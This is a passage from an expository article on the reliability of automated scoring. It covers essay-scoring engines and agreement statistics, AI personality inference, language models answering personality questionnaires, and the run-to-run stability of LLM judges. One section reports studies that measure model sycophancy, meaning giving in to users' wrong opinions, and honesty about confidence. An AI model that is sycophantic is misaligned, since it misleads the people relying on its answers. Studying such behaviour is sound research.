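The engine standardizes each feature, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result to the mean and standard deviation of a single human rater. Organization and development get the most weight. The two topic comparisons get only about 15% on average, so the score depends little on whether the essay uses the vocabulary of its topic. The weights can be set by regression on human scores or by expert judgment. One fixed set of weights for all grades and exams did about as well as weights optimized for each topic.

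Essay length still affects the individual features, although the developers tried to keep it out. For example, the engine adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A flawless essay of 100 words therefore has an error rate of 1%, while one of 400 words has a rate of 0.25%.

### One essay with two scorers, or one student with two essays

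Attali and Burstein tested the e-rater engine on more than 25,000 essays from seven school grades, two GMAT tasks and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Two trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 6. The researchers built the scoring models on the first rater's scores and compared the results with the second rater's. In nine of the ten groups, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did. The exception was the GMAT task in which candidates criticize a flawed argument. In the sixth grade, for example, the two raters had a plain kappa below 0.30, while e-rater's kappa with the second rater was between 0.30 and 0.33, depending on the model.

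They also found almost 2,000 students who had each submitted two essays on different topics to Criterion, ETS's online writing service. For these students they could correlate a scorer's mark for one essay with the same scorer's mark for the other:

| Scorer | Correlation between a student's two essays |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.51 |
| Average of two human raters | 0.58 |
| E-rater V.2 | 0.59 |

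Only these two-essay correlations estimate the reliability of the scores as a measure of the student, because each student in the agreement study wrote only one essay. Agreement between two human raters gives the reliability of human scoring for that essay, but agreement between a human and an engine does not give the reliability of either, because they are different instruments. The two-essay design also treats human and engine alike, without using either one's scores as the standard for the other.

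The table also shows how much of the error comes from the essay and how much from the rater. Adding a second rater raises the reliability of human scores from 0.51 to 0.58. An unlimited number of raters would raise it only to about 0.67, if rater noise keeps shrinking in proportion to the number of raters. The remaining third of the variance comes from differences between essays by the same student. A second essay therefore raises reliability more than a second rater does. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two essays, each marked by one person, should reach 0.68.

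A high correlation between students' scores on two essays does not make a scorer valid. In the data for their 2004 paper, Attali and Burstein found that word count alone had a two-essay correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a single human rater and 0.60 for the full engine. Some students habitually write more than others, and word count measures this very consistently. The engine's correlation also varied a lot by grade, from 0.40 for ninth graders to 0.76 for twelfth graders. With 200 to 350 students in each grade, some of that variation is chance, but a single overall figure could badly mislead a ninth-grade teacher.

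### Quadratic weighted kappa and the usual thresholds

Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard agreement statistic for essay engines, weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Suppose an engine and a human each score 100 essays from 1 to 3. Both give 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes, and they agree on 60 essays. Pairing their scores at random would give an average squared difference of 1.20. If the other 40 essays are all one point apart, the actual average squared difference is 0.40 and the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40/1.20 = 0.67. If 20 of them are one point apart and 20 are two points apart, the average is 1.00 and the weighted kappa is 0.17. Plain kappa is 0.39 in both cases.

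Writing out the squares gives an equivalent form, where X and Y are the two sets of scores:

quadratic weighted kappa = 2 cov(X, Y) / (var(X) + var(Y) + (mean of X − mean of Y)²)

Quadratic weighted kappa equals the correlation between two scorers if their scores have the same mean and the same spread. Otherwise it is lower, so a difference in severity reduces it, as it reduces the agreement version of the intraclass correlation (ICC).

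Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the criteria that most large testing programs have since used:

- The quadratic weighted kappa and the correlation between engine and human should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between engine and human should be at most 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the engine's mean minus the human mean, divided by a standard deviation, should be at most 0.15 in either direction.

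Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the choice of a 0.70 correlation in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so an engine with that correlation accounts for about half the variance in the human scores.

The mean difference detects a constant bias, which a correlation does not. The program in the first section that gave every essay 8 points too few, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, would have a standardized difference of −0.8 and fail clearly. On e-rater's six-point scale, where human scores had a standard deviation of 1.31, the limit is about 0.2 points. Definitions of this statistic differ in whose standard deviation is the denominator. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software package that evaluates engines, warns that values from version 7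 on will differ from those of earlier versions, which followed Williamson's definition.

### Why an engine can agree with a human better than a second human does

The 0.70 rule treats the human scores as if they were free of error. To see what the error does, write a human score as H = T + E, where T is the average over endlessly many raters, and let M be the engine's score. The human's random error has nothing to do with the engine, so cov(M, H) = cov(M, T). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

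corr(M, H) = corr(M, T) × SD(T) / SD(H)

The last fraction is the square root of the reliability r of one human's scores. Therefore

corr(M, H) = corr(M, T) × √r, and corr(M, T) = corr(M, H) / √r

The second equation is Spearman's correction for attenuation, applied to noise in only one of the two variables. In practice, r comes from the correlation between two human raters' scores.

If two human raters' scores correlate at r = 0.70, each rater's scores correlate with the true scores at √0.70 = 0.84. A perfect engine, one that always gives the true score, therefore correlates with a human's scores at only 0.84. Any engine whose scores correlate with the true scores above 0.84 will agree with a human better than another human does. For example, an engine at 0.90 correlates with a human's scores at 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.75. Such an engine is closer to the average judgment of many raters than a single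 rater is.

Attali and Burstein (2006) wrote that an engine could not in theory agree with humans better than humans agree with each other, because human inter-rater reliability limits the relation between human ratings and any other measure. In their own sixth-grade data, however, the kappa between engine and human was higher than the kappa between two humans. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, proves that the limit is the square root of the inter-rater reliability.

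The same algebra shows what Williamson's thresholds demand of an engine. If the engine's mean and spread match the human's, weighted kappa and correlation coincide, and the table gives the correlation with the true scores that an engine needs to pass:

| Reliability of one human | Highest possible correlation with that human | Needed to reach 0.70 | Needed to stay within 0.10 of human agreement |
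|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The 0.70 rule requires an engine's agreement with human raters to be at least 0.70, which is almost impossible when the raters are unreliable and easy when they are reliable. The 0.10 rule requires that agreement to be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, which is easier when the raters are unreliable. An engine that passes on one essay topic and fails on another may therefore be equally good on both, because the raters may have been more reliable on one topic than on the other.

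Many public benchmarks use the average of two raters as the target, which is less noisy than one rater. If each rater has a reliability of 0.70, their average has 0.82, and a perfect engine would correlate with it at √0.82 = 0.91. An additional human, no better than the first two, would correlate with it at √(0.70 × 0.82) = 0.76. Uto calls these the theoretical ceiling and the human-like ceiling and estimates both for two public collections. ASAP contains school essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, which raters scored on six traits. The averages, in quadratic weighted kappa, are:

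| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| An additional human with their average | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Standard engine with their average | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger engine with their average | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Perfect engine with their average | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The standard engine is BERT, an earlier language model, which Uto trained further on scored essays. The stronger engines come from other research groups, whose test conditions differed somewhat. They seem to have passed the level of a single human rater, while the standard engine, on average, has not. Its 0.54 on ELLIPSE is not directly comparable with the humans' 0.50, because the engine was compared with the average of two raters and the human figure compares single raters. The engine's higher figure therefore does not show that it has passed a single rater.

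For students who wrote two essays, the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and a human's score on the other was 0.53. Measurement error in both scores lowers this correlation, so the correction divides it by √(0.59 × 0.51), the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result is 0.97, so the part of the human scores that is consistent across essays is nearly the same as the consistent part of e-rater's scores. Attali and Burstein take this as evidence that e-rater and human raters measure almost the same thing.

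Correcting for noise in human ratings removes only errors that are independent of each other. If human raters are all impressed by length, that preference becomes part of the true score T, and an engine that rewards length gets credit for it. Uto adds that raters who share a bias can make the estimated ceilings too high, since averaging does not cancel the shared part. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects more broadly to a widely publicized 2012 study that declared engines as accurate as human readers. Perelman argues that the study never defined writing ability and that half of its samples were one-paragraph responses rather than essays, and correcting for noise would fix neither problem.

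### PRMSE: removing the human noise from the comparison

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, argue that the usual agreement statistics make it impossible to compare engines whose human scores differ in quality. Researchers at ETS had proposed an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which measures the engine's distance from the human true scores:

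PRMSE = 1 − MSE(M, T) / var(T)

Here MSE(M, T) is the average squared difference between the engine's score and the true score. An engine that gives every essay the average true score has a PRMSE of 0, and one that always gives the essay's true score has a PRMSE of 1.

Researchers cannot observe the true score T, but they can estimate the engine's mean squared error against it. The human rater's random error E adds its variance to the mean squared difference between the engine's score M and the human score H, so MSE(M, T) = MSE(M, H) − var(E). To estimate var(E), researchers need some responses with two human scores. If the two raters are equally severe, var(E) is half the average squared difference between their scores.

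Take the rater from the first section, with a true-score variance of 80 and an error variance of 20, and a careless colleague with the same true-score variance but an error variance of 80. The same engine has these results:

| | Careful rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the rater's scores | 100 | 160 |
| Average squared difference between engine and rater | 44 | 104 |
| Reduction relative to the rater's observed scores | 1 − 44/100 = 0.56 | 1 − 104/160 = 0.35 |
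| PRMSE | 1 − 24/80 = 0.70 | 1 − 24/80 = 0.70 |

The engine looks much worse on the statistic in the third row, which RSMTool also reports, when it is compared with the careless rater. PRMSE is the same for both raters.

PRMSE does not yet have an agreed pass mark. To look for one, Casabianca and colleagues took a picture-description item from an English test for schoolchildren, on which the engine had a PRMSE of 0.986, and added random noise to its scores until the PRMSE fell to 0.46. On the full test of 32 items, the typical difference between students' recalculated total scores and totals based on human marking rose from 2.5 points to about 6.7, against a standard deviation of about 60. On a 16-item version, it rose from 7.9 to 16.7, and the share of students who stayed in the same performance level fell from 99% to 90%. The totals already changed noticeably at PRMSE values between 0.70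 and 0.80. Inaccurate scoring of a single item can therefore affect total scores, especially on a short test.

Their experiment also shows why a testing program should keep checking the difference in means. When the researchers shifted the engine's average by a little under 0.18 true-score standard deviations, enough to exceed Williamson's limit of 0.15, the PRMSE was still 0.955. They also report an item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no mean difference but a PRMSE of only 0.25. The classical model can hardly produce that combination, so one possible cause is a poor estimate of the human error from too few double-scored answers. In the English test, only 568 of 11,532 students had two human scores on the written items.

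Like the agreement statistics, PRMSE covers only one particular essay, so an engine could have a PRMSE of 1 and still rank students poorly.

### Splitting a single essay

Few testing programs have two comparable essays from each student. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, suggest a way to estimate reliability from only one. They adapt the split-half method, dividing the sentences of each essay into two parts as the method usually divides test questions. The engine scores both parts, and they correlate the two scores and use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of scores on the full essays.

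Debelak and Ziegler estimated split-half reliability on the 12,976 ASAP essays. They trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on 60% of the essays to predict the human scores, and cut each essay into a first and a second half with about the same number of sentences. The scores of the halves correlated at 0.63 in the validation set and 0.66 in the test set, or 0.77 and 0.80 after the Spearman-Brown correction. In a second analysis, where the engine only sorted essays into high and low quality, the corrected figures were 0.91 and 0.92. Debelak and Ziegler consider these reliabilities, which range from 0.77 to 0.92, sufficiently high.

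The upper end of that range depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. For the high-or-low analysis, Debelak and Ziegler used Yule's Q, which multiplies the two cells where the halves agree, multiplies the two where they disagree, and divides the difference between the products by their sum. In the test set, the engine rated both halves low for 60.6% of the essays, both high for 17.9%, and the halves differently for the remaining 21.5%. Yule's Q for this table is 0.84 before the projection. Cohen's kappa, which they mention as an alternative, would be 0.48. The lower figures in the range, which come from ordinary correlations, are probably the better guide.

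Debelak and Ziegler acknowledge that splitting essays in half can create unnatural texts, especially if one half gets the odd sentences and the other the even ones, as in earlier work on e-rater-style features. An engine's behavior on such texts may be a poor guide to its behavior on real essays. Cutting in the middle keeps the sentences in order, but then one half has the introduction and the other the conclusion, and the two may differ in quality. DistilBERT rated about 64% of the whole essays in the test set as high quality, but only 33% of the first halves and 24% of the second. The Spearman-Brown formula does not fit an engine that gives essays lower scores for being short, because the engine's score for a whole essay is not the sum of two parallel parts.

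Even if the two halves of an essay were perfectly matched, the split-half figure could not replace the correlation between two essays, because both halves are written on the same topic and the same day.

Debelak and Ziegler also tested robustness, meaning whether scores stay the same under changes that should not matter. They inserted ten random letters into each essay. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98, but nearly 9% of the test essays dropped from high to low and almost none rose. They treated inserting 50 letters as a test of validity, because the score should then fall. The correlation was still about 0.93, and more than 22% of the essays dropped. Yule's Q was above 0.99 in both tests. It stays near 1 as long as nearly all the changes go in one direction, so, like the consistency version of the ICC, it does not detect that an engine has become more severe. Whether ten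 typos should move an essay from high to low depends on the scoring guide, and the same number of typos affects a short essay more than a long one.

### How a state testing program checks its engine

Texas uses an automated engine alongside hand scoring for STAAR, its statewide school tests, and calls this hybrid scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) includes exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its evaluation metrics, and also covers the engine's confidence in its scores. Both metrics compare two scores for the same answer, so neither measures how much a student's score depends on which question was asked.

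A testing program that collects several written answers from each student can estimate reliability across them with little extra work. The English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied has six written items, and Cronbach's alpha across them was 0.81. This estimate counts variation in a student's performance from topic to topic as error, but it misses variation from day to day because all six answers come from one sitting.

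## Personality scores inferred by models and personality questionnaires answered by models

Besides scoring essays, programs can estimate people's personality from transcripts or recordings of their speech. Researchers usually estimate the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The object of measurement is still a person who can come back another day, so all three designs from the first section apply. When researchers instead have language models answer personality questionnaires, they compute the same coefficients, but the results depend on what they count as a respondent.

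### Traits inferred from interviews

Many employers screen applicants with automated video interviews. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) trained machine-learning models on the words, voices and facial expressions in 1,073 mock interviews. They trained some models to predict the interviewees' own questionnaire answers and others to predict ratings by people who had watched the videos. They then estimated test-retest reliability in another sample of 99 people, and found mixed evidence of reliability for the models trained on observers' ratings and little for those trained on self-reports.

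Hickman and colleagues did not rely on Cronbach's alpha because it can be low even if automated scores are stable. A learning algorithm picks the cues that together best predict its target, so it tends to pick cues that overlap little, such as fast speech and frequent smiling. The test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar has a low alpha for the same reason. Retesting avoids this problem, but more things count as error, such as practice, changes in anxiety, or telling a different story the second time.

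Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, had 1,444 students talk to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and fill in a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, then trained an algorithm to infer the traits from the students' text. They checked internal consistency and split-half reliability, retested 61 students, and judged reliability "overall acceptable". The retest sample is small, so a retest correlation of 0.70, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.81.

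In the test sample, the chatbot scores correlated with the questionnaire scores for the same trait at 0.48 on average. The chatbot's scores for different traits correlated at 0.35. The algorithm therefore separated the traits poorly, perhaps because a general factor such as writing fluency influenced several scores. A student's fluency is the same in both halves of an interview, so a split-half coefficient counts its influence as true-score variance.

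Agreement with a questionnaire is also weak evidence of reliability. By Spearman's formula, if the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the errors are independent, a correlation of 0.48 shows only that the chatbot scores have a reliability of at least 0.48² / 0.90, or about 0.26.

With general language models, researchers no longer need to train a scorer for each trait. Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts and found an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports, about as high as for specially trained models. Conversations seem to work better than posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations between chat-based and questionnaire scores from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with an average of 0.46, about the same as in the older chatbot study. Conscientiousness was again a problem, since its chat-based scores clustered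 with extraversion rather than with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores.

Reliability over time remains a weak point. *Can large language models assess personality* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a purpose-built model on the interview answers of 685 people. The language models predicted traits as well as the purpose-built model or better, but their test-retest reliability was insufficient. *Beyond traditional interviews* examines a trained algorithm whose scores were somewhat stable over seven months but fell short of the usual reliability standards. The algorithm explained 32% of the variance in observers' ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness, but only 12% of the variance in self-reports. The observers and the algorithm had seen the same video, so part of their agreement may come from shared mistakes. For example, if observers wrongly take fast talkers for extraverts,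 the algorithm learns to do the same.

Some studies reduce the scorer's noise by averaging repeated scores. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), GPT-4 chatted with each person and then scored the transcript three times, and the researchers used the average. Rescoring cannot reduce error from the conversation, because all three rounds use the same transcript.

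### Whose differences alpha measures

Cronbach's alpha is high when respondents, the rows in the table of answers, who score high on one item also score high on the others. With human respondents, nobody needs to ask what the rows are. When language models answer, the researcher has to choose, and the same alpha can mean quite different things:

| Rows of the table | Where the differences come from | What a high alpha indicates |
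|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training, including habits in using the answer scale | The models differ in the same direction on all the items |
| Personas given to one model | The descriptions that the researchers wrote | The model follows each description consistently across items |
| Wordings of the prompt for one model | The wording | A change of wording moves all the answers together |

The last row is easy to misread. A model with a perfectly stable personality would give the same answers under every wording, so its scores would not vary and alpha would be undefined. A high alpha across wordings means that the total score depends on the wording. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to apply psychometric standards to models, describes tests given across many prompt variations and requires a trait measurement to pass every check of reliability and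 validity. The validity checks are necessary because alpha alone could not distinguish a trait from an effect of the prompt.

Another problem with personas is that alpha can be high even when the simulated people give very few different sets of answers. In an extreme case, a researcher simulates 1,000 people, half of them young and half old, and the model answers 2 to every item for the young and 6 for the old. Alpha is exactly 1.00, because each person's answer to one item predicts all their other answers. Yet the sample contains no more information than two respondents would provide, because there are only two different sets of answers.

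Real simulations are less extreme, but some come close. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had a language model answer four scales about retirement as if it were various Americans. When the model was given only age, gender and country, 224 simulated people produced only 27 different sets of answers to a six-item scale about planning for the future, and the ten most common sets covered 88% of the sample. With seven demographic facts, 267 simulated people produced 151 different sets. When the model was also given hundreds of a real person's answers to another survey, 270 simulated people produced 244.

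Garzón and colleagues also grouped the simulated people by age and gender and computed a one-way intraclass correlation, treating each group as a target and its members as raters. For retirement saving, it was 0.17 with seven demographic facts and 0.06 with the survey answers. Researchers usually want a high intraclass correlation, but here a higher value means that simulated people of the same age and gender are too much alike.

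Stereotypes raise alpha only if they differ from each other. When the personas were based on three demographic facts, average scores on the seven-point planning scale had a standard deviation of only 0.16, and the researchers describe the reliability of the scales in this condition as degraded. Alpha is most likely to be high when there are only a few kinds of persona and they differ widely.

### Response style as a source of internal consistency

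High alphas across models are common. Han, Choi and colleagues (*Value Portrait*, 2025) collected 520 short replies to everyday questions and asked people how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. They assigned a reply to a value, such as power or tradition, if people's ratings of the reply correlated at 0.3 or more with their scores for that value. They then asked 44 language models the same question. Alpha, computed across the answers of multiple models, ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. Han, Choi and colleagues conclude that the replies assigned to each value consistently measure the same construct.

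Two other explanations are possible. One is the length of the scales. The benchmark contains 549 strong correlations between replies and ten values, so a scale can have dozens of items. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a 40-item scale has an alpha of 0.76 when the average correlation between its items is only 0.07.

The other explanation is that the models use the answer scale differently. The benchmark also covers the Big Five, on a six-point scale. DeepSeek's chat model scored between 3.75 and 4.26 on all five traits, and an older version of Mistral Small scored between 1.86 and 2.40. In people, higher neuroticism tends to go with lower scores on the other four traits, so the simplest explanation is that one model agrees with most replies and the other with few. Han and colleagues subtract each model's average rating before they compare its values, which removes such differences from the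 reported profiles. They do not specify whether they computed alpha before or after the subtraction. If they computed it before, differences in how readily the models agree could account for much of the alpha.

Psychologists call a habit of answering in one direction, whatever the question, a response bias. The usual safeguard is to mix forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A nervous person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write this as a model of the answer x that respondent i gives to item j:

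x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b the respondent's bias and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. To get a trait score, researchers flip the reversed items, which gives θ a positive sign but b a negative one.

Consider a ten-item scale with a noise variance of 1 for each item. In one population the trait has a variance of 0.9 and the bias 0.1, and in the other it is the other way round. Every item has a variance of 2 in both. On a scale with only forward items, the total score has a variance of 100 × (0.9 + 0.1) + 10 = 110 in both populations, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/110) = 0.91 in both. If half the items are reversed, the bias cancels out of the total:

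| | Alpha | Share of the total score's variance that comes from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trait, ten forward items | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Mostly trait, five forward and five reversed | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Mostly bias, ten forward items | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mostly bias, five forward and five reversed | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On the forward-only scale, alpha cannot distinguish the two populations at all.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether trait or bias variance dominates in language models' answers by giving 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with a nearly even mix of forward and reversed items. They treated each model as one respondent and, for each trait, correlated respondents' average answers to forward items with their average answers to reversed items. In their statistical model, the covariance of the two averages is the bias variance minus the trait variance, so the correlation is negative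 if traits dominate and positive if bias does. Depending on the trait, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the language models.

The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the models' correlations stayed clearly positive without them.

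The researchers then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including behavioral tasks such as choices between lotteries. The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but fell to about zero on balanced scales, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 measures, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

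The collapse of alpha on balanced scales slightly overstates the role of bias. In the last row of the example, alpha is 0.00 although half of the variance in the total score comes from the trait. Bias makes forward and flipped items correlate negatively, which lowers alpha even though the bias cancels when the items are added up. With ten items, alpha is negative whenever the bias variance is more than nine times the trait variance. The estimated shares of 81% to 90% are therefore better evidence than the alphas, and they still leave 10% to 19% for traits.

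Bias also changes a model's apparent profile. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale looks neurotic if the researcher uses only forward items, and calm if the researcher uses only reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026 and found that their average bias was about half that of the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48). Human respondents averaged 0.09. Among open-weight models, bias varied little with size.

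The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a general eagerness to please does not explain it. Meyer and colleagues note that their study covers only each model's default behavior, and that many questionnaire items, such as one about liking parties, may not make sense for a language model. They do not conclude that models lack stable dispositions.

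Reversed items do not remove the effect of social desirability. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. Social desirability therefore counts as trait variance in this framework, and it can raise alpha even on a balanced scale.

Alpha can also be high when the scale's structure is in doubt. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) presents a questionnaire for the personality of chatbots. In its second experiment, the researchers found no stable factor structure, meaning that the answers did not group into dimensions as the theory predicts. They computed alpha for the planned dimensions and got 0.96 for agreeableness, 0.95 for conscientiousness and 0.97 for service, but only 0.22 for assertiveness, which is one part of extraversion. If the items do not form separate dimensions, a general impression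 of each chatbot as good or bad could produce most of these values.

### Repeating only the random draw

Researchers who use simulated respondents can repeat a measurement with exactly the same respondent, question and wording, changing only the random numbers the model uses to pick its answer. This kind of repetition has no human equivalent. Milano and Marocco (2026) did this in *Beyond Persona Prompting* but declined to call the result test-retest reliability. They argue that a human retest also includes changes in the person and the occasion.

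Milano and Marocco trained small additions to two open models so that each model would answer as a person with given Big Five scores. They drew 500 sets of scores from a distribution that matched human data and had each simulated person answer short questionnaires twice. Total scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average, which they call generative stability. Published retest correlations for short human questionnaires are often between 0.65 and 0.85, but they warn against treating generative stability as equivalent to human retest reliability. Generative stability depends on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

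The design does offer a rare illustration of the theorem that alpha cannot exceed the reliability. The theorem requires uncorrelated item errors, which researchers can never be sure of with people. Here the model draws each answer independently, so the correlation between the two runs directly estimates the reliability for this kind of repetition. The average alphas were 0.54 to 0.65, a little below the stability figures. Alpha was no higher than stability in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, questionnaire and trait, and 0.02 higher in the other.

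People who answered the same items had average alphas of 0.69 and 0.73, so the simulated respondents were somewhat less consistent than real ones. But the simulated respondents' differences in personality came from the human data. Alpha here measures how faithfully the model turns trait scores into answers, not whether the model has a personality of its own.

Milano and Marocco also checked for a flattering response style. They compared the simulated traits' correlations with grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination to those in published research, and the patterns matched at 0.87 on average. But a crude pattern that treats neuroticism as bad and the other four traits as good, with no input from the model, matched at 0.82. They therefore rely on a regression that separates the traits. It gave the expected result for grit and leadership in all ten trained versions of the models, and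 weaker results for self-esteem and procrastination.

### Whether self-reports predict behavior

The best defence of questionnaires for models is that some of them predict what the models do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts at prediction failed because they used the Big Five. Even in people, such broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The researchers instead used the Theory of Planned Behavior to ask about the intention to do one specific thing, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

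The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's wrong opinions), honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The pooled correlation was 0.40. The strongest correlations for Big Five traits on the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. To check the main findings, the researchers also ran an analysis that removes differences in response style.

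On the fourth task, however, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show it more. Including this task lowers the pooled correlation to 0.25. Correlations also varied widely between models, from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

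Each correlation measures differences between about 54 runs of a single model. The runs vary in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy the questionnaire asks about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Within one conversation, the questionnaire may therefore cause the behavior it appears to predict.

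They tested this by putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how people use models. The link held up for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophancy was not consistent from one conversation to the next, and no questionnaire can predict behavior that has a reliability of zero. This result therefore doesn't prove that the questionnaire was at fault, but the questionnaire still can't be used to forecast sycophancy.

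Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations and left their behavior as hard to predict as before.

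## The same judge asked the same question again

Rescoring reliability is easier to measure for a language model that judges other models' answers than for a human rater, because the model can judge the same answer any number of times. Many researchers still run a judge only once. They fix its version, set its temperature to zero, and assume that another run would give the same verdicts. Ayyagari (2026) tested this assumption in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

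### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari had ten models answer each prompt in three benchmarks once and saved the answers. Four judges then evaluated the saved answers ten times each, so any difference between runs came from the judge. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed older model and picks a winner or declares a tie. On MT-Bench (80 two-part prompts), it gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

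Ten runs form 45 pairs. The flip rate of a comparison is the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If the candidate wins seven runs and loses three, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 21/45 = 0.47. If only one run's verdict differs from the rest, the rate is 9/45 = 0.20. The conditional flip rate is the average flip rate over the comparisons whose verdict changed at least once.

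The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average flip rate of 4.9% on the 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. Its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of them, and the flip rate within that group was 39.6%. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari counted a flip when the order of two models' scores on a question changed, including a change to or from a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first part | Conditional flip rate on Arena-Hard |
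|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% | 40% |

The judges' flip rates on Arena-Hard cover a forty-fold range, but their conditional rates are all near 40%. The share of comparisons that are unstable ranges from about 0.4% for Haiku 4.5 to over 13% for Sonnet 4.5, and the verdicts on those comparisons split in much the same way for every judge. The conditional rates are close to the 40.7% that would result if the number of wins on the unstable comparisons were spread evenly from one to nine.

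The conditional rate also falls with the number of runs, because extra runs turn up more comparisons with a rare dissenting verdict. The same even spread would give 50% with five runs and 37% with twenty. The plain flip rate estimates the probability that two runs disagree, however many runs the researcher collects, so it is better for comparing studies.

Ayyagari ran all four judges on one cloud platform and did not prevent it from reusing stored answers to repeated requests. Any reuse would make the flip rates too low, and more frequent reuse for Haiku 4.5 could explain part of that model's near-perfect consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform accepts, and a larger allowance might raise or lower its flip rate.

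### Why the ranking hardly moved

The rankings that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced were much more stable than its verdicts. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Lower down, two Llama models with almost equal win rates changed places in four of the ten AlpacaEval runs.

The classical model explains the difference. If a win is coded as 1 and a loss as 0, the verdicts on a candidate that wins half of its comparisons have a variance of 0.25. The noise variance is half the average squared difference between two runs, as in the estimate of human error for PRMSE. The squared difference is 1 when the verdict flips and 0 otherwise, so a flip rate of 4.9% means a noise variance of about 0.025. The rescoring reliability of a single verdict is then 1 − 0.025/0.25 = 0.90.

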